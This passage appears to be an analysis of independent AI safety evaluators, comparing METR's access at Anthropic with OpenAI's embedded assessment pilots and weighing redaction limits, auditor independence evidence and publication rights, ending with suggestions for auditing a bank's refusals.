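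Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, what it calls "employee-like access". The team's six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

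OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

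| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, for four months | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks |
| Redactions | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
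| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May the assessor say how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's limit on internal-only models is serious if Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise, because the public will hear only about the models that OpenAI has released. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some power over the company will see them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

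OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its terms aren't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

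By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had treated its assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding. If so, Apollo should report that it could not determine the answer, and readers shouldn't take that as reassurance.

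Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may make the models safer without making OpenAI accountable to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. But the agreement with the assessor should set a deadline, such as 90 days, or the company could delay an embarrassing finding for as long as repairs continue.

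### Whether audits lend approval without scrutiny

Critics have long argued that audits mainly reassure people. Verma and colleagues quote an older description of auditing as turning untrustworthy practices into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". Under Local Law 144, for example, an employer can advertise an AI hiring tool as independently audited even if the auditor only calculated a few ratios and never checked whether the tool picks the right people.

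Good evidence on auditor independence comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which mattered most, but it is still strong evidence that who picks and pays auditors affects how accurately they report.

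The case of Anthropic shows what outside evaluators can learn from access to unpublished material. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version of the report, which called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2, and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. No outsider could have learned this from the public report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

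Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

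A reviewer's right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't redact anything, but readers can't tell from one published review whether a veto has kept others from appearing.

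None of these reviews could force Anthropic to change anything, and a company that dislikes its assessors can let a voluntary agreement lapse. A legal duty removes that option, but New York City's experience suggests that such a duty achieves little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them and the authority rarely checks.

The bank can apply much of this without waiting for a law. Its ombudsman could choose the assessor, who would receive a fixed fee whatever the result. The assessor could publish the findings without needing the bank's permission, leaving out only personal data and details that would help fraudsters. A second assessor could recheck ten of the 59 refusals, without the first knowing which ten. If the first assessor passed a refusal that the second can't trace, the bank should throw out the audit and start again.
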